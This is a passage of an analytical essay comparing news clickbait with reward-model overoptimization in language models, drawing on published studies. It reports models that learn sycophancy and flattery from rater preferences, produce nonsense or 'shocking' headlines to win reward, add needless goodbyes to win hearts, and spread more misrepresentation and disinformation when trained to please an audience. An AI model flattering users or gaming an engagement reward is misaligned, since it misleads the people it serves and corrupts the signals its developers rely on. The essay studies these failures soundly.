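Removing all prediction error would show whether the problem is a wrong prediction or the wrong measure. If the policies in the 2022 experiments had trained on the gold model's own scores, picking the highest-scoring answer could never have lowered the gold score, and the downturn would have disappeared. But if an editor knew the exact click-through rate of every possible headline, they would pick the one with the most clicks, and the clickbait would get worse.

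Gao and colleagues name measurement error as a second source of overoptimization, but their experiments leave it out. Clickbait is mainly measurement error. Newsrooms make some prediction errors too, but those errors lose them clicks, so correcting them would only make clickbait more effective.

### A decline with no wrong predictions

A toy model with invented numbers proves that measurement error alone can produce the whole rise and fall. Let x be the share of a headline that is tease, from 0 for a plain headline to 1 for pure tease, and suppose that

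clicks = 1 + 2x

reader value = 1 + x − 2x²

The second expression equals (1 + 2x)(1 − x), the number of clicks times the value per click. More tease brings in more readers but gives each of them less value.

| Share of tease (x) | Clicks | Value per click | Total reader value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

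A little tease helps because it attracts people who would have missed a worthwhile article. Value to readers peaks at x = 0.25, where its slope, 1 − 4x, is zero, and by x = 0.5 it has fallen back to its level at x = 0. An editor who maximizes clicks chooses x = 1, which triples the clicks but leaves readers with zero value, even though no one has made a wrong prediction.

The gain over a plain headline is x(1 − 2x), which has the same form as the best-of-n formula, d(α − βd), with α = 1 and β = 2. We therefore can't infer from a curve's shape which kind of error produced it. Finding this curve for headlines would confirm the middle claim but would not yet be evidence for the strong one.

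A prediction error could have the same result. Suppose the editor asks readers how much they got from each article. They answer accurately, but the survey only covers headlines with x between 0 and 0.25. A straight line through the two ends of that range predicts a value of 1 + 0.5x, or 1.5 for pure tease, when the true value is zero. The editor again chooses x = 1. This time, surveying readers about a few pure-tease headlines would reveal the error. Counting more clicks on those headlines would only confirm that they get three times as many as plain ones.

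If clicks are 1 + ax and value per click is 1 − bx, total value rises at first only if a is larger than b. Otherwise, readers lose from the start. The summaries in Serra-Garcia's experiment seem to be close to the point where a equals b, since an extra click added about as much to readers' knowledge as a poorer summary took away.

### Why people click on things they regret

Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, described curiosity as a kind of deprivation people feel when they notice a gap in their knowledge. It is intense and brief, it makes people impulsive, and satisfying it tends to disappoint them. Wasike gives the example of a headline that begins "Why You've Never Heard of This" and ends with "Top Travel Destination". Someone with no travel plans may click just to fill the gap.

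*The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes curiosity from two other reasons to seek information, the need for facts to make a decision and the pleasure of dwelling on good news. A click counts the same whichever motive produced it. In laboratory work that Aubin Le Quéré and Matias review, people are less curious when they have almost no idea of the answer, or are nearly sure of it, than when they are somewhere in between. A trivial question can therefore arouse more curiosity than an important one if the reader's uncertainty about it falls in that middle range.

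When clickbait is deceptive, the reader makes the prediction error by expecting something the article does not contain, so the click accurately records a choice that the reader made by mistake.

People can also choose badly when they know what they are getting. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare online platforms to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away, though refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine.

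In their model, each user has a reflective self and an impulsive self and views items one after another. Each item is worth v on average and costs W in time. After each one, the reflective self still wants more with probability q, and otherwise gets nothing further from the visit. With probability p, which the researchers call moreishness, the item hooks the impulsive self and the user moves straight on to the next without considering whether to leave. On average,

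benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The last term in each line comes from the part of the visit after the reflective self wants to leave. When visits get longer, the platform can't tell from their length whether q or p has risen, so it can't tell whether users are better or worse off.

If only p rises, users lose from the start. But moreish items may also be more enjoyable, and then benefit can rise before it falls. The following table uses invented values, W = 1, q = 0.5 and v = 1.5 + 2p:

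| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.81 | 6.2 | About 0 |
| Higher | 0, because the user quits | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that in both cases the content that maximizes engagement leaves the user with no benefit. The platform in their model tries to help its users and harms them only because it assumes that people want whatever they consume. The model explains why people stay too long better than it explains deception, because its users correctly estimate what a visit is worth before they start.

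### Whose preference declines?

One reply is that clicks reveal people's real tastes. Someone who reads celebrity gossip every lunchtime and tells a survey that they want more foreign news may just be giving a respectable answer. The "decline" would then exist only by the critic's standards. The toy model can't be used to settle this, because what readers value is one of its assumptions. Kleinberg and colleagues also make an assumption when they treat the reflective self's wishes as the person's "actual" preferences. They do allow that content can appeal to impulse without harming anyone, and that removing a temptation, such as chips at a party, isn't always best.

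Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, looked for this conflict in American social media users aged 18 to 24. Of the 38 people who passed the other screening checks, 34 showed a gap between what they said they wanted and what they engaged with. The researchers interviewed 20 of them, who often engaged with posts from unreliable sources despite wanting high-quality information. To reduce the pressure to give respectable answers, the researchers asked them to build a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants chose better sources and found the result more satisfying than a feed designed for engagement. However, it is easy to choose good sources for somebody else, and none of the participants had to use the feed they built.

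The reply is weak when a headline deceives, because a reader who clicks to learn one thing and finds another hasn't shown that they wanted the article. It is much stronger when the article satisfies the curiosity its headline raised. Researchers could settle particular cases by asking people who have read an article whether they would have opened it had they known what was in it. If most say yes, the critic is imposing a preference. This test would use the reader's own standard, though embarrassment might distort some answers.

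### Clicks and the four types of Goodhart's law

All four types apply to clicks, and the regressional type is the mildest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a team that drafts basketball players by height alone, and suggests that ordinary statistical reasoning can largely deal with it. An editor can likewise allow for luck by assuming that a headline that tested extremely well is really somewhat closer to average.

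Causal Goodhart describes most of what people dislike about clickbait. Important stories attract clicks, but adding "You won't believe what happened next" to a dull story also attracts clicks without making the story better.

The toy model shows extremal Goodhart, because clicks and value rise together up to x = 0.25 and then move in opposite directions. In the language-model experiments, the suspected cause of extremal Goodhart was a reward model that gave wrong scores to unfamiliar answers. Clicks on extreme headlines, however, are still counted correctly, and only their relationship with value changes.

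Adversarial Goodhart appears when a platform ranks articles by clicks and publishers write headlines to exploit the ranking. The models in the 2022 experiments were probably too weak to do this kind of thing, but headline writers have always been able to, so in this respect clickbait may be a better guide to future models than those experiments.

### Readers learn, but a fixed reward model does not

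A second difference is that the reward model usually stays the same while a policy trains against it, so the thousandth flattering answer scores as high as the first. But readers change their behaviour, as they did when Upworthy's style lost its novelty, and people who see a headline as manipulation think less of its publisher. Too much clickbait can therefore lower the click-through rate, whereas in the language-model curves the proxy score keeps rising.

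A user who quits gives publishers a correction that a training run lacks, but it may come too late. In the table for the two-selves model, visits keep getting longer while the benefit falls from 2 to 0, and then the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey". A platform that measured only engagement would see it rise until the user left.

Readers also learn to distrust a style, but that doesn't remove the incentive behind it. Writers can switch to a formula that readers don't yet recognize. Vijaykumar's experiment with true and false posts suggests that honest publishers who used the old one lose credibility too.

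The contrast is weaker over several training runs, because developers can collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. But retraining can reduce flattery only if the raters have come to dislike it.

### Raters also judge by first impressions

The best defence of the comparison is that raters' preference labels resemble clicks more than the labels in the 2022 experiments did. A rater usually reads two answers and picks one without acting on either to see how it turns out. If raters favour answers that merely look good, even a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will favour those answers too.

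Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found such a conflict between ratings and benefit. Sycophancy means agreeing with users too much or flattering them. In two of the experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves as someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. Those who read an endorsement rated themselves 62 percent more "in the right" in one experiment and 43 percent more in the other, and they were less willing to apologize or make amends. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, and the effects were smaller but in the same direction. Across the three experiments, people rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were about 13 percent more likely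 to say they would come back.

This is close to the toy model, with ratings in place of clicks. But the experiments compared only endorsement with disapproval, so they can't show whether a little validation would have helped. Also, nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologize.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens when a reward model learns such a bias perfectly. Suppose raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief to one that corrects it 60 percent of the time. By the reward model's formula, agreeing answers then score log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher. Suppose also that the starting model agrees with false beliefs 20 percent of the time, and that answers of each kind all get the same score. The optimized model's behaviour depends on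 the weight of the KL penalty:

| Weight of the KL penalty | Share of answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| No optimization | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 94% |

A mild preference among raters becomes nearly universal behaviour in the model. Collecting more comparisons would not help, because the reward model already predicts the raters' preferences correctly. Shapira and colleagues therefore call sycophancy "a feature of the preference distribution". Checking that raters agree may not catch the problem, because raters who work under the same conditions may share the same bias (*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026).

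Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For 30 to 40 percent of these prompts, answers that went along with the user's mistake scored higher on average. Best-of-n made models more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others. The researchers did not ask people to judge the same answers, so these results don't show which error caused this.

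*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' choices with the majority view of three human judges, using answers rewritten to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as jargon or flattery. For vague answers and for jargon, the reward models disagreed with the humans more than half the time, so they were predicting human preferences wrongly. For list formatting, they disagreed only about 15 percent of the time. Human raters favoured lists in a sample of the reward models' training data, choosing the formatted answer 65.5 percent of the time when only one of the two had such formatting.

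It is harder to say whether the raters are wrong to like lists, since a list can make an answer easier to use. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where the public compares chatbots, similarly warns that longer, more confident or emoji-filled answers may win votes without containing better information, and that this effect is hard to separate from genuine preference. The speed of a reply may also affect the vote.

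The human judges in the rewriting experiment chose the more flattering answer only about half the time, while AI judges chose it 75 to 85 percent of the time. The human result seems to conflict with the findings of Cheng and colleagues, perhaps because the flattery was different. One rewritten answer praised the user's "insightful question" about exercise, which is easy to see through. Being told that you were right in a quarrel, as in Cheng and colleagues' work, is probably harder to resist.

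Ordinary preference data contain a weaker bias than those quarrels might suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly each answer in three datasets validated the user. The share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more validating exceeded the share in which it was less validating by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where paid workers act as users, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples people from five countries to study diverse values. Ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the preference for validation also appeared where the user was right, and in those cases the raters had good reason to reward agreement.

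The datasets differed most when users made moral claims that the grader judged invalid, with a gap of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The conversations and raters also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how people were asked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people judge differently when they pick a personal favourite than when the task makes them think about values. If so, developers can reduce measurement error by changing whom they ask and what they ask them, but a newsroom that counts clicks can't improve its questions because it doesn't ask readers anything.

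## What happens when a language model is trained on clicks and user reactions?

Training a language model on clicks or user reactions usually increases them, but often makes the writing worse. Researchers have seen nonsense phrases, needless goodbyes, and the word "shocking" in almost half of a model's headlines. The closest anyone has come to plotting quality against the strength of training is an experiment by Meta, which trained a chatbot to win heart emojis and tried two strengths. The chatbot's helpfulness score fell at the lower strength and fell further at the higher one. None of these experiments measured what readers or users gained from the text, so there is better evidence that this training damages the writing than that it harms the people reading it.

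### A nonsense headline with a near-perfect score

In *Clickbait?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) built an early system for writing sensational headlines in Chinese. They based its reward on comments rather than clicks. They collected about 170,000 Tencent News headlines that had drawn many comments, added a similar number of plain headlines written by a summarization program, and trained a scorer to tell the two kinds apart. On a test sample of 100 headlines, the scorer agreed with people about what was sensational 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

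Training a headline-writing model to maximize this score produced text that the scorer rated incorrectly. One headline, in translation, was "Ten design principles for wearable devices, this message message pity introduction". It scored 0.99996 out of 1, which is a prediction error because the headline is garbled and not at all sensational.

The remedy was to balance the reward against imitation of human headlines. For each article, training minimized

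(1 − α) × reward loss + α × imitation loss

where α is the scorer's rating of the headline that a person wrote for that article. If the human headline was already sensational, the model mostly learned to copy it. If it was dull, the model mostly chased the reward. At first this still left too much weight on the reward, about 76 percent on average, and a few unnatural phrases remained. They went away when the researchers dropped the dullest headlines from the training data.

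Annotators then judged 60.8 percent of the system's headlines sensational, compared with 42.6 percent for a model trained only to imitate and 57.8 percent for the human headlines. They judged 79.4 percent of the system's headlines fluent, almost the same as for the other two. The annotators rated only sensationalism and fluency, and a fluent headline can still mislead. For one article, the imitation model wrote "View: the trap of economic recovery in India", while the balanced model wrote "Will India become the next China?", which is fluent but omits the warning.

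### From 0.7 percent "shocking" to 43.7 percent

Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2026), in *Why it Works*, worked on the same problem with real clicks. Their data came from the Upworthy Research Archive, and they added the text of the articles behind the headlines. The standard approach is to take two headlines that Upworthy tested for one article, mark the one with the higher click-through rate as preferred, and fine-tune a language model on many such pairs with DPO. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model.)

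*From What Works to Why It Works*, a research abstract, reports that this training raised the share of the model's headlines containing the word "shocking" from 0.7 to 43.7 percent. Hyperbole also increased, and the model's vocabulary narrowed. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) reports that clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common, the model overused its five most frequent words, and rare words disappeared.

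A single headline test could not make a newsroom use "shocking" this much more often. Suppose that 0.7 percent of draft headlines contain the word, and that an editor always picks a draft with it if there is one. With four drafts per article, about the usual number at Upworthy, the word would appear in 2.8 percent of the chosen headlines. To reach 43.7 percent, the editor would need 82 drafts per article.

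Some of what the model learns from such pairs must be noise. Sudhir's example is a pair of headlines about the death penalty, one with 19 clicks from 3,017 impressions and the other with 26 from 2,974. He credits the 38 percent difference in click-through rate to the framing. But with so few clicks, two equally attractive headlines would differ by at least that much about one time in four. Such errors partly cancel over thousands of pairs, but they make it harder for the model to learn anything subtler than the effect of a few strong words.

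Wang, Sudhir and Zhou's remedy is to give the model possible reasons why headlines won, as well as showing it which ones did. A second language model looks at small batches of headline pairs and proposes hypotheses about why the winners won, such as that they centred on a protagonist or included details that mattered to the audience. The researchers test whether each hypothesis improves the generated headlines across the training data, then search for the best combination. The headline-writing model gets this list of hypotheses as part of its input during fine-tuning. The list is meant to influence the direction in which the model moves from its starting point, while an existing DPO setting limits how far it can move.

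In a comparison based on 23,437 tested headlines, human evaluators preferred the version with hypotheses 38 percent of the time and the standard version 31.5 percent of the time. Clickbait, hyperbole and the loss of vocabulary all decreased, although the method targeted none of them. A direct penalty on clickbait, advice from human experts, and hypotheses from four other systems each failed to improve every measure at once.

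The gains were largest when training data was scarce. This suggests that the remedy works at least partly by reducing prediction error, because a model trained on few examples is more likely to wrongly attribute a headline's win to a word like "shocking". If so, clickbait and overoptimization share both a fault and a remedy in this case, as the strong claim requires.

The remedy does less to correct measurement error. It can use the hypothesis that curiosity gaps attract readers, but if these gaps reliably win clicks and then disappoint people, testing the hypothesis against click data will not reveal the disappointment. Human evaluators could not detect it either if they judged only the headlines, because it is the article that disappoints readers.

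These results also don't settle the middle claim. The figures for "shocking" cover only two points, before and after training. Researchers could get more points by training the model at several settings of the DPO limit, then asking people who had read the articles whether each headline had served them well.

### "Happy Monday!"

*Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) studied what happens when the training data doesn't come from A/B tests. Most companies have years of records showing how each headline or product description performed, but not how an alternative would have performed. A listing with "affordable" in its title may get more bookings simply because the room is cheap. A model trained on those records might describe a luxury lodge as affordable.

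To show the effect, Loghmani used answers from Academia Stack Exchange, a site where people vote on answers to questions about university life. Answers and questions posted on Mondays got higher scores than those posted on Fridays, and page views followed the same weekly pattern, so the likely reason was heavier traffic, not better writing. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained a model on the result. The phrase could not have earned any votes, because it was added after people had voted.

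| Training | Answers containing "Happy" | Answers containing "Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Imitation of the answers | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| Preference training (DPO) on the scores | 21.2% | 11.8% |

After imitation training, "Happy" appeared in about one answer in seven, the expected rate if about a seventh of the answers date from a Monday. Preference training raised the rate well above that. This is an example of causal Goodhart. Because the experimenter planted the false cause, the increase can't be explained by readers liking the greeting.

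Loghmani then used the Upworthy tests to measure how useful old records are for training. One set of models learned from pairs of competing headlines. The other learned from one random headline per test, to imitate the records of a publisher that never ran tests. Both sets had to pick the winners of tests they had not seen. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the largest model scored 0.82 with the full tests and 0.74 with the imitation records. The imitation records contained only about 26 percent as many headlines, which may explain part of the gap.

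A publisher that trained and tuned a model on its own records would also have restrained it too little. Developers usually set the penalty that restrains a model by testing it on held-back data of the same kind. That test selected a penalty of 18,000, but the model picked real winners best with a penalty of 50,000. At the lower penalty, its predictions still followed the months in which Upworthy's visitors happened to click more.

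Loghmani's simulation defined true quality as how positive a sports headline sounded, so quality could be measured exactly. The reward combined quality with the popularity of the team named in the headline. Training on this mixed reward raised quality from 0.45 to 0.73, compared with 0.92 for training on quality alone, and the model named popular teams far more often. In a harder version, negative headlines also came with more popularity, which almost exactly cancelled the reward for sounding positive, and quality reached only 0.49. Estimating the effect of popularity and subtracting it raised quality to 0.84 in the first version and 0.85 in the harder one. Popularity diverted much of the optimization away from quality, but quality never fell below its starting level.

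### Subject lines and advertisements

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, sends users emails that each contain one post. The subject line used to be the first few words of the post. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to improve the subject lines with ChatGPT, which at first made them worse. For a post about a petition, ChatGPT wrote "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!", which got only 56 percent as many clicks as the post's opening words.

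The researchers then trained a reward model on about 50,000 comparisons from live tests, and used it to choose between ChatGPT's line and the post's opening words. The reward model predicted the winner 66.85 percent of the time. With this system, visits to Nextdoor rose by 1 percent. Without the reward model, ChatGPT's lines had lowered visits by 6.5 percent, or by 2.8 percent when ChatGPT was instructed to extract words from the post.

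Users sometimes clicked more often on the more informative line. One post began "Good morning neighbors." ChatGPT's alternative, about the writer's boyfriend leaving and taking the only car, got more clicks. ChatGPT also had little room to invent anything because it was extracting text. However, the researchers did not measure whether people found the emails more useful.

Nextdoor also tried choosing from more candidates. The reward model's average score was 1.18 times the single-candidate score with two candidates and 1.42 times with five. In the live test, however, using more than two candidates did not clearly increase engagement further. Zeng and colleagues suspect this was due to noise in the test. If the result is real, it matches the flattening that Gao and colleagues found, with actual engagement in place of the gold score. That would mean the reward model was mispredicting clicks,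 which is a problem for Nextdoor whether or not clicks are good for its users.

Meta reports a clearer case of overoptimization in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025). The company trained a model called AdLlama to rewrite advertisers' text, using a reward model trained on about 7 million pairs of human-written ads that were identical except for the main text. The reward model still predicted which ad had the higher click-through rate only 57 percent of the time.

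In a ten-week trial with 34,849 advertisers, those with AdLlama got a click-through rate 6.7 percent higher than those with a model trained only by imitation (roughly 3.3 percent instead of 3.1). The estimate is imprecise, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 13 percent. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more versions of their ads, so they apparently found its suggestions usable.

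Meta chose to release that version. During training, the reward model's score kept rising, but after a certain number of steps the text became irrelevant or repetitive. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to overoptimization, citing Gao and colleagues. They report the decline but don't measure it, so the paper doesn't show how text quality changed as the score rose.

To decide when to stop training, Meta's researchers monitored scores from a second reward model trained on different ads and asked people to compare small samples. The second model can help detect text that exploits a quirk of the first, but not an ad that wins clicks by misleading people, because it also learned from clicks. The researchers acknowledge that advertisers usually want purchases, and say they used clicks because purchases are too rare to learn from easily. They did not report whether AdLlama increased sales in the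 trial.

### Hearts at three strengths

Another group at Meta did vary the strength of optimization. Users of the Meta AI chatbot give a heart to about one reply in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

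| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from live users | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | Baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Helpfulness seems to fall faster as hearts increase. It fell 4 points over the first 9.7-point gain in hearts, or about 0.4 points for each point gained, and another 12 points over the next 18 or so, or about 0.7 for each. An overoptimization curve should steepen like this as it falls, but the first gain in hearts is so uncertain (anywhere from 1 to 19 percent) that the steepening may not be real.

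Helpfulness doesn't rise at first, and the design made an initial rise unlikely because the baseline chatbot was already being trained for helpfulness, much as the comparison group in Serra-Garcia's experiment was already being paid for informing readers. The helpfulness score also comes from another reward model, which all three chatbots were trained to satisfy, so it isn't a proper gold reward. As the weight on hearts grew, the share of the total weight given to helpfulness fell from 70 percent to 54 percent, so some of the drop in helpfulness may simply reflect weaker training for it. Han and colleagues similarly describe the trade-off as unavoidable with a fixed optimization budget. Yet they write in their introduction that the 28 percent gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16 percent drop.

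People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. As a result, the most heavily trained chatbot began to say goodbye when there was no reason to end the conversation. Sometimes it did so turn after turn, such as when a user kept typing gibberish.

But goodbyes can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. If each goodbye gets twice the usual number, raising their share of replies from 0.72 to 2.8 percent adds about 2 percent to the total, but the actual increase was 28 percent. Most of the increase must have come from something else, probably the more cheerful tone the researchers noticed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

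Unlike the nonsense headline, the cheerful replies did get hearts from real users, as the reward model predicted. Whether those users were better off depends on what a heart indicates, and the only evidence here is that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active a week or two later. Happy users may both give hearts and come back, in which case getting more hearts from users would not make them more likely to return.

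### Competing for a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competing for an audience makes models less honest. They used two open models of about 8 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different life stories, who each said which message they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They used GPT-4o to check the messages for false or harmful content before and after training.

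Their best-known result is that social media posts won 7.5 percentage points more than half of their contests against the untrained model's posts, and contained 188.6 percent more disinformation. In absolute terms, the share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. The other model went the opposite way:

| Model and training | Wins above 50 percent | Posts with disinformation |
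|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 1.7% |
| Qwen, trained on winners | +5.4 points | 4.0% |
| Qwen, trained on winners and comments | +7.5 points | 4.8% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 7.8% |
| Llama, trained on winners | +2.8 points | 6.6% |
| Llama, trained on winners and comments | +2.4 points | 5.5% |

Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate. But across all three tasks, unwanted content increased in most cases, including misrepresentation in sales pitches and populist rhetoric in campaign statements. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the figure in the article was at least 78.

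The pattern weakened when El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. On average, populism still rose by 19 percent and misrepresentation by 18 percent. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

It is also unclear how much of the increase came from pleasing the audience. Qwen's sales pitches gained only 0.08 points from training on winners, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent. That is a rise from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, which may be chance. Fine-tuning a model on its own writing may also slightly increase misrepresentation, whichever messages are used. A control model trained on randomly chosen messages would separate this effect from the effect of pleasing the audience.

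A simulated audience may reward made-up claims more than a real one, because it cannot look anything up or regret a purchase. El and Zou partly tested this with people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2 percent of 925 comparisons, so the gain in appeal carried over to human readers. But those readers only said which description would make them more likely to buy, and never received the product.

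### Two episodes at OpenAI

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably flattering. It praised bad ideas, and OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Three days later, the company began to withdraw the update.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

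This resembles Meta's experiment with hearts, in which a new reward based on users' reactions also competed with older ones. OpenAI's case is weaker evidence because the company changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison with and without the ratings. Before the release, automatic evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model.

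In March 2026, OpenAI reduced teaser-style endings in another ChatGPT model, GPT-5.3 Instant. In an invented example, an answer about baking bread ends by mentioning one mistake that ruins most loaves and offering to reveal it. This ending creates a curiosity gap, as a clickbait headline does, but it prompts the user to send another message instead of clicking on an article.

These endings resemble clickbait, but a model could have learned them without being trained on engagement, either from the many web pages that use them or from raters who like an offer of further help. Training on users' reactions also does not always encourage such endings. Meta's chatbots trained on heart reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, because users usually gave hearts when a conversation was ending.

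## Did platforms stop the drift by replacing the click with other measures?

Facebook and YouTube probably made the crudest clickbait less profitable, but there is no good evidence that they stopped the drift. Publishers and video makers soon found ways to game several of the new measures. After one change at Facebook, people shared more news from less reliable outlets and less from more reliable ones.

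### Upworthy's rise and fall on Facebook

Upworthy grew from about 5 million visitors a month in early 2013 to 87 million that November, mostly by getting people to click on and share its stories on Facebook. Its traffic then fell to 68 million visitors in December, 49 million in January and about 20 million by November 2014, according to figures the company gave for NPR's *Upworthy Was One Of The Hottest Sites Ever* (2017).

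Many people blamed a news feed change that Facebook announced in December 2013. The feed is the ranked list of posts each user sees. In *Helping You Find More News to Talk About*, Kacholia and Ji (2013) wrote that it would show more high-quality articles and fewer meme pictures because surveyed users preferred the articles. They did not mention headlines. They said Facebook would also pay closer attention to how often people clicked on articles on their phones, so this change did not replace the click as a measure.

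Other sites with similar content lost visitors at the same time. Digiday's *Facebook withdrawal* reports that between November and January, traffic fell 51 percent at Upworthy, 47 percent at Elite Daily and 16 percent at the Huffington Post. Monthly visits from Facebook to Mental Floss, a magazine of curious facts, nearly doubled from 1.9 million to 3.7 million, according to Poynter (2014). This pattern suggests that Facebook's change mattered, but HuffPost noted that some other viral sites gained visitors.

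Upworthy's founders changed their explanation for its falling traffic over time. In Business Insider's *Facebook Changed How The News Feed Works*, Peter Koechley called November a freak month driven by a few hugely popular posts, and said Upworthy had since become choosier about its stories. The company blamed itself when traffic was still falling that spring, according to the Benton Institute's *Upworthy’s Traffic Is Still Headed Down* (2014). By 2017, Eli Pariser told NPR that a big part of the reason was that Facebook wanted to promote its own content.

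Facebook announced its first rule against clickbait in August 2014. By that January, Upworthy had already lost 38 million of the 67 million monthly visitors it would lose by November, so the rule could only have contributed to the later losses. Munger dates Facebook's penalty for deceptive headlines to November 2013, nine months before the announcement. That earlier date would make Upworthy's collapse a clear case of a platform repairing its measure.

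### Facebook's rules against clickbait

El-Arini and Tang (2014) announced that first rule in *News Feed FYI*. They explained that clickbait got many clicks, so the feed ranked it higher and showed it to more people. Yet when Facebook surveyed users, 80 percent of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide before clicking whether to read an article.

Facebook therefore added two signals based on what people did after seeing the article. One was how long people stayed away after clicking a link, since someone who came straight back had probably not found what they wanted. The other compared the number of clicks with the number of likes, comments and shares.

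But time away is still a proxy. Digiday objected that the rule might penalize publishers who deliver news efficiently. A reader who wants a football score and finds it in the first line returns to Facebook within seconds, just like a reader who feels cheated. Facebook made further changes based on reading time in 2015 and early 2016, according to Fortune (2016).

Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016), in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed*, wrote that the first rule had "helped" but that two years later publishers still relied on clickbait and users still complained. Facebook then began to judge the headline itself. Staff sorted tens of thousands of headlines by whether they withheld information needed to understand the article and whether they exaggerated its content. Software then learned which phrases were common in clickbait and rare elsewhere, much as a spam filter does. If a site or Facebook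 page consistently posted such headlines, its links appeared lower in the feed until it stopped.

This still let a publisher use clickbait now and then. *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* (Babu, Liu and Zhang, 2017) explained that Facebook was beginning to judge individual posts as well, and to detect withholding and exaggeration separately, which it had found worked better. "When She Looked Under Her Couch Cushions And Saw THIS…" withholds information, while a headline that calls ginger tea the secret of everlasting youth exaggerates.

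None of these announcements gives the amount of clickbait before and after a change. The 2016 post is the most informative because Facebook admitted in it that the 2014 rule had not been enough. But Facebook was introducing a replacement at the time, so it had reason to stress what was left to do.

A headline filter also cannot measure an article's quality. Quartz's *Facebook can't kill clickbait* argued in 2016 that Facebook had picked the easiest part of an article to study. A publisher can put a sober headline on a low-quality article, and it still has reason to do so if it earns money from page views and reaches readers through Facebook.

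### Begging for likes

Once likes, comments and shares affected ranking, some publishers began asking for them. *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook* (Silverman and Huang, 2017) gives the example "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" In December 2017 Facebook began ranking such posts lower, using a model trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. It extended the rule to comments in November 2018 and to the audio in videos in January 2019, which suggests that people were asking for engagement there too.

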